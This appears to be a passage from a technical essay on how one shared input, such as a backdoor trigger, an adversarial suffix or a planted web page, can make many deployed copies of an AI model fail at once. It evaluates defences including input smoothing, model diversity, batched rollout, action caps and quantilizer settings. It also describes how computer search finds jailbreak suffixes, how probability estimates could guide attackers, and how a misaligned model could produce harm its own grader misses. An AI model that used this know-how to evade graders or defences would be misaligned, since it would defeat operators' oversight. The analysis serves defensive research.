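Using inputs from real use would make the results easier to apply. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past traffic or a small trial release, and continuing to track the highest failure probability after launch. But past traffic can't represent a new tool, a new group of users or next year's date, and these changes reach many copies at once.

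### Graders with the same blind spots

A person can't read millions of outputs, so a language model usually decides which ones are harmful. Its random errors are fairly easy to deal with. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs in the example where two inputs caused 45 failures each. The measured failure rate doubles to about 1.9%, and the estimated correlation falls from 0.90 to about 0.42. The two bad inputs still stand out, and someone who reads a sample of the flagged outputs will soon notice the false alarms.

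It is much worse if the grader consistently fails to recognise the harm on those two inputs, because the test then shows no failures, even when it is rerun with more samples. This is most likely when the grader is the model under test or a close relative of it. A model that doesn't classify sending a customer list to an unknown address as harmful may both send the list and grade that action as harmless. In half of the experiments by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini was both the target and one of the two graders. The choice of grader mattered even when the target was Llama-3.1-8B. With random letter changes, 1,000 attempts succeeded on 98% of requests according to one grader and 88% according to the other.

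Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that its grader doesn't detect. A grader from another developer would help if it makes mistakes on different inputs. For agents, it is often better to check what happened, such as whether any file left the company's network, than to judge the text. A harmful email with a polite explanation would then still count as a failure.

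### Rare inputs that are easy to find

A bound on how often triggers occur in ordinary traffic limits the risk of accidents but not of attacks, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. If one random string in a trillion worked as an adversarial suffix, a tester would need to try about three trillion for a 95% chance of finding one. Yet Ben-Tov and colleagues were able to make 1,200 suffixes for a single small model, because a computer search can measure which changes bring a string closer to working.

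The measurements of rewordings suggest that an attacker could also improve a plain-language request step by step. A change that raises $p(x)$ from one in ten million to one in 10,000 makes the request 1,000 times more likely to work, although neither version would be likely to work in a single try. Angell and colleagues note that estimates of these small probabilities could guide such a search. The same estimates would help a developer find the weaknesses first.

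To measure how hard a trigger is to find, a developer has to give people or programs the access a real attacker would have and record how much effort they need. Attackers in the 2026 contest needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures can't be used to infer how often ordinary web pages would cause harm, or the reverse. The developer should then run each successful input many times, because an attack that works on 5% of copies calls for a different response than one that works on 95%.

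Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to make this kind of search more efficient. A tester with a fixed budget could have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the attack questions, or pay for 10 to 100 times as many from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

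A failed search is weak evidence of safety. Jones and colleagues note that an automated search can miss the worst input because it targets the wrong area or gets stuck. It can also find inputs so rare that nobody would meet them by chance. They matter little for accidents but a lot if someone else can find them too. With a backdoor, the attacker doesn't have to search, while a tester who doesn't know the trigger may have no partial successes to guide the search.

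To attack a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, an attacker needs only to find an input for which harmful actions make up 1% of the base distribution, provided those actions rank as the most useful. A developer who tests only the imitation model should therefore count any input that raises the probability of harmful actions to 1% as a successful attack.

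## Reducing the chance that one input moves every copy

Suppose a trigger $x$ reaches $m$ copies, and a fraction $a$ of them act before anyone can stop them. The expected number of failures is

$$m\,a\,p(x).$$

With 10,000 copies, nobody to stop them and $p(x) = 0.9$, the expected number of harmful actions is 9,000. An operator can try to reduce any of these factors. Rewording inputs, using a second model and retraining aim to lower $p(x)$. Access rules and caps lower $m$, and running copies in batches lowers $a$.

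### Giving copies different versions of an input

Software can change a shared text slightly for each copy by rewording it, reordering it or selecting different documents. If the trigger remains after the change with probability $s$, and then causes a failure with probability $p$, about $nsp$ of $n$ copies fail. With $s = 0.05$ and $p = 0.9$, that is 450 of 10,000 copies.

Each copy needs its own variation of the text. If the operator rewords the text once and sends the new version to every copy, the expected number of failures is still 450, but it now comes from a 5% chance of 9,000 failures.

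Varying which documents each copy reads works regardless of what the trigger looks like. If fifty web pages answer a question about equally well and each copy reads five at random, a page planted among them reaches only about 10% of copies. However, copies sometimes miss the best page, and some documents, such as a company's current price list, usually have no substitute.

Changing the input text works best against triggers that depend on an exact sequence of characters, such as adversarial suffixes found by computer search. Small changes often break these suffixes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes several altered versions of a prompt, has the model answer each one, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Without the defence, suffix attacks worked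 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open models. With more than six altered versions, they worked less than 1% of the time on either model.

The operator pays for every extra answer, and the model becomes less accurate on ordinary tasks. When the defence changed 5% of characters and used 20 versions, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The damage could be worse for an agent, because a random change to an account number or file name can cause harm.

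SmoothLLM came with a mathematical guarantee, which assumed that a suffix always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found a gradual decline instead. For one kind of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate after } k \text{ changes} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

This is a measured value of $sp$, averaged over suffixes. It starts at about 31%, falls to 4.4% after six changes and never drops below 1.3%. For 10,000 copies, those rates mean about 3,050, 440 and 130 failures. Grading errors may explain part of the last figure, since Robey and colleagues noticed that some graders counted a model's complaint about a garbled prompt as a successful attack. But if a few suffixes survive almost any change, an attacker could find one by testing and use it.

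Changing characters is much less effective against a trigger that works through its meaning, because a forged instruction with a few typos is still easy to understand. Robey and colleagues also tested an attack in which a language model writes and revises persuasive prompts. SmoothLLM cut the attack's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Later defences reword the prompt instead. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) recommends this because changing characters lowers performance on ordinary prompts too much. Summarising the prompt will probably remove a string of gibberish, but a faithful summary will keep a forged instruction.

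In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested five defences against fluent attacks that rely on meaning. They gave 100 prompts from public sources to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attackers had not adapted the prompts to any of the defences.

| Defence | What it does | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes characters and takes a vote | 15.2% |
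| Semantic smoothing | Rewords the prompt and takes a vote | 16.0% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hides words, has the model fill them in and takes a vote | 10.7% |
| Erase-and-check | Deletes the end of the prompt and checks what is left | 13.2% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that is unusually hard to predict | 11.5% |

In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than without the defence. The largest increase was on Microsoft's Phi-4, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. But Phi-4's measured rate also fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter, which flagged no prompts and so can't have affected any answers. A change of 13 or 14 points can therefore occur even when a defence has no effect. The results are weak evidence that the defences made the models less safe, but they show no consistent benefit either. The clearest improvement was on IBM's Granite,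 where self-denoised smoothing halved the rate from 56% to 28%.

Some newer methods may do better. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tested its defence against attackers who could adapt to it, and between 2% and 22% of attacks still worked against the better of the defence's two versions. At those rates, a trigger shared by 10,000 copies would cause between 200 and 2,200 failures on average.

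The vote in these defences has the same weakness as a vote between copies. A majority of ten altered versions is almost never harmful if each has a 4.4% chance of giving a harmful answer, but it is harmful 99.8% of the time if each has a 90% chance.

Varying standing instructions also makes it more likely that some copies will receive a bad wording. For one question discussed earlier, one of 25 rewordings raised the failure probability to 0.28. If an operator divided 10,000 copies evenly among 25 wordings and one of them was that bad, about 112 copies would fail. Choosing a single wording at random for all the copies would give a 4% chance of about 2,800 failures and a 96% chance of avoiding the bad wording. The expected number of failures is the same, so variation is worthwhile if large failures are disproportionately harmful. Variation also requires more testing, because if one set of instructions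 takes 3,000 test runs, 25 sets take 75,000.

### Dividing the work between different models

In the test by Pratap and colleagues, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts when they had no defence. An operator might therefore gain more from choosing a better model than from altering the input. The operator might also divide the fleet between two models so that a trigger for one doesn't affect all the copies.

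Suppose half of $n$ copies use model A and half use model B, and a trigger for model A also works on model B with probability $t$, the transfer rate. The expected number of exposed copies is

$$\frac{n}{2} + t\,\frac{n}{2} = \frac{n(1+t)}{2}.$$

If a fleet of 10,000 copies is split evenly between two models, a trigger that works on only one model exposes 5,000 copies. The attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. At those rates, a trigger would expose an average of 7,200 to 9,050 copies, although any particular trigger would expose either 5,000 or 10,000.

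There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. On a Stanford leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

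The 60% is how often two models choose the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas $t$ is how often the second model fails at all when the first does, so the 60% can't be used as a value for $t$. Wrong answers in an exam are also different from harmful actions. Still, the result makes it unreasonable to assume that $t$ is near zero. An operator can estimate $t$ by collecting triggers that work on one model and running them on the other.

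Developers' names are a poor guide to whether two models will make the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. On the Stanford leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

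More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An operator who picks the two most capable models may therefore pick two with especially similar weaknesses.

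Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from surprising events, which mislead every forecaster at once. If harmful actions are also less correlated among people than among models, a quantilizer would gain more variety from a model that imitates many different people than from a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first.

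Adding more models helps only up to a point. With $k$ models in equal shares and the same transfer rate $t$ between every pair, the expected number of exposed copies is $n(1+(k-1)t)/k$, which approaches $nt$ as $k$ grows. At $t = 0.44$, the expected number is 7,200 for two models, 5,520 for five and never less than 4,400. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* makes a similar point about accuracy. No method of choosing between models' answers can succeed when all the answers are wrong. On 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, every model it tested was wrong.

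A second model can also be easier to attack than the first. Based on their rates in the contest, a fleet split evenly between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have an average attack success rate of 4.5%, nine times the rate for Opus alone. The split makes sense only if the second model is nearly as safe as the first, or if avoiding a failure of the whole fleet justifies accepting many more small failures.

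Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends varying models, training methods and prompts, but warns that this may reduce consistency or efficiency. The operator also has to test and maintain more than one system. Even an operator using a single model can, with little effort, follow the paper's suggestion to treat unanimous agreement in a new or ambiguous situation as a possible warning sign.

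### Running copies in batches

An operator who has to run 10,000 copies on the same input could run them in 100 batches of 100 and check the results after each batch. If the input makes every copy fail, the first batch fails and the operator cancels the rest, so 100 copies do harm instead of 10,000.

This works only if the harm becomes visible before the next batch starts. If a new batch of $b$ copies starts every $\Delta$ minutes and the harm takes $D$ minutes to show, the number of failures is roughly

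$$b\,p(x)\left(1 + \frac{D}{\Delta}\right).$$

If a new batch starts every ten minutes and the harm takes five hours to show, about 3,100 copies fail. Waiting five hours between batches would limit the failures to 100 copies, but the whole job would take almost three weeks.

Batches that grow in size are faster. The operator could run 10 copies, then 100, then 1,000 and finally the other 8,890, with a five-hour wait after each of the first three batches. The waits add only 15 hours in total, and a trigger that makes every copy fail would cause ten failures before the operator could stop the run. A weaker trigger with $p(x) = 0.05$ has a 60% chance of causing no failures in the first batch, but only a 0.6% chance of causing none in the second.

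The operator should check for unusual actions as well as visible damage. A backdoored copy that downloads an attacker's script might do no damage for weeks, but the download appears in the records immediately. The check also has to recognise the harmful action, because if a grader consistently approves it, all the batches will run.

Running copies in batches doesn't protect against every shared trigger. A backdoor triggered by New Year's Day, for example, activates in every copy running that day, regardless of when each one started. An operator can test for this by running a few isolated copies with the date set a week ahead. A web page can also change after the first batch has read it. Giving later batches a saved version of the page that the first batch read avoids this problem, but they then use older information. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, stopping after the first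 batch may be too late.

The same reasoning applies to changes to standing instructions. The operator can give the new version to 1% of copies, chosen at random so that they meet a normal mix of users, and keep the old version for the rest. In the hypothetical version of the Grok incident, 100 replies could easily have included no hateful ones, so the operator should base the length of the trial on the number of actions rather than copies or days.

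Gradual release has to cover every change that affects what copies read, including code updates like the one behind Grok's failure in July 2025. If that update had affected only 1% of Grok's replies, users would have seen roughly 99% fewer bad replies.

Gradual release delays improvements and requires the operator to support two versions at once. The delay is dangerous if the change removes a trigger that attackers are already using. In that case it may be safer to switch every copy back to the last version that worked well, if the operator has a reliable record of which version that was.

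### Limiting reach and repairing the model

Few people or programs should be able to change a text that thousands of copies read. An operator can require a second person to approve edits to standing instructions, lock tool descriptions to specific versions so that publishers can't silently change them, and stop copies from editing shared records that other copies treat as instructions. These rules slow ordinary work. For example, an agent that can't edit its own instruction file can't save useful lessons there.

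The operator can cap how many copies act on one source, even though it can't control who writes on the public web. For example, the software could record which documents a copy read before making a payment. After 100 payments that relied on the same document, it would hold further ones until a person approved them. A planted document could then cause at most 100 bad payments before the review, however many copies read it.

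Capping consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and public posts, is better than capping reading, because thousands of copies may have a good reason to read the same price list. When a source is popular, legitimate actions will have to queue. An attacker can also post the same text on many pages, so the software should count close matches together, although text thoroughly rewritten for each page might still evade the cap.

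The useful limit on messages between copies is the number of recipients. At the success rate in the OpenClaw trials, a harmful message would eventually stop spreading if each copy could send it to only one other copy, but that limit would make many kinds of teamwork impossible.

Once an operator finds a trigger, the quickest response is to block that exact text, but this doesn't stop reworded versions. The developer can then train the model to behave safely when it reads the trigger, which lowers $p(x)$ in every copy that gets the new weights. The training should include many variations of the trigger, since the model may otherwise learn to recognise only the version it saw. Even then, the training can't be relied on to cover attacks that haven't been written yet. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences, including some that trained models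 on known attacks, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

Retraining is expensive and can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the trigger. Earlier test results may no longer apply, so the developer has to repeat the tests and release the new weights gradually too.

### Changing the quantilizer

The simplest change to a quantilizer is to raise $q$. Selection can multiply the chance of harm by at most $1/q$, so a larger $q$ lowers this limit. If harmful actions make up 0.1% of the base distribution on some input and rank as the most useful, about 1,000 of 10,000 copies take a harmful action at $q = 0.01$, compared with about 100 at $q = 0.1$.

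Raising $q$ also makes the copies less useful. If the usefulness of actions follows a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the top 10% about 1.8. A larger $q$ does require less computation, since approximating the quantilizer takes ten draws per action at $q = 0.1$ instead of a hundred at $q = 0.01$. But if 90% of the actions in the base distribution are harmful, the failure probability is still 0.9 even at $q = 1$.

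A quantilizer could also refuse to act on unfamiliar inputs, where there is less reason to trust an imitation of human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning, where developers often train a model to pursue a goal while penalising it for straying from a base model that only predicts. The paper shows that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. Such a predictor weighs several hypotheses about how the trusted party would behave, so in unfamiliar situations it can give some probability to actions that the trusted party would never take.

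The paper's alternative principle is "Don't do anything I mightn't do". One way to apply this to a quantilizer would be to train several predictors and give each action the lowest probability any of them assigns to it. If three predictors gave an action 3%, 2% and 0%, the quantilizer would never take it. With the probability left over, the quantilizer would ask a person what to do.

This could work well against gibberish. Pratap and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 90% of suffixes found by search had a perplexity above 1,000, far higher than that of ordinary text. But in their own test of the perplexity filter, fluent attacks didn't look unusual at all. Several predictors also wouldn't disagree about a planted backdoor if they had all learned from the same fake demonstrations. Training each predictor on data from different contributors would help if a single contributor had supplied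 all the fakes.

A shared input can also make every copy refuse at once. A new tool or the start of a new year could make them all stop and ask for help, and an attacker could halt a fleet by adding nonsense to a page that all the copies read. A mass halt is usually better than a mass harmful action, but not if the copies run something that people depend on.

Shah's proposal to draw the base distribution from many slightly varied situations can also help, depending on when the selection happens. If the designer pools the variations before selecting, a trigger that works in only one variation out of ten can still make every copy fail at $q = 0.01$. If each copy instead gets one variation at random and selects only from that variation's actions, about 1,000 of 10,000 copies fail. The bound on expected cost is the same in both cases, at $1/q$ times the average cost across the variations. Separate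 selection has a smaller worst case because a bad variation can't supply actions to copies that received a good one. However, a copy also can't use an excellent action that appears only in another variation.

### Which remedies to apply first

If the remedies worked independently, their effects would multiply. Suppose a cap limits a trigger with $p(x) = 0.9$ to 1,000 copies, half the copies receive a rewording that breaks it, and batches let only 10% act before someone intervenes. The expected number of failures would fall from 9,000 to 45. But one well-written forgery could survive the rewording, work on a second model, look familiar to a quantilizer and fool the grader that checks each batch. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that don't depend on recognising or disrupting the trigger:

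1. Restrict who can change widely read texts, and record exactly what each copy reads. This costs some convenience but needs no changes to the model.
2. Cap payments, deletions and other consequential actions that rely on one source, and limit how many copies each copy can message.
3. Start large jobs in growing batches, and release new instructions, tools and weights gradually. Allow enough time between stages for harm to show.
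4. For a quantilizer, raise $q$ as far as the task allows, and have each copy select within its own variation of the situation.
5. Vary the selection of documents where good substitutes exist. Reword or alter the text only if tests show that this breaks triggers without damaging ordinary work.
6. Add a second model if it is nearly as safe as the first and the measured transfer rate is low enough to justify the cost.

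When someone discovers a trigger, the operator should immediately use whatever controls are already in place to stop the affected actions and block the text. The operator can then retrain the model, but needs to release the new version gradually, like any other change that reaches every copy.
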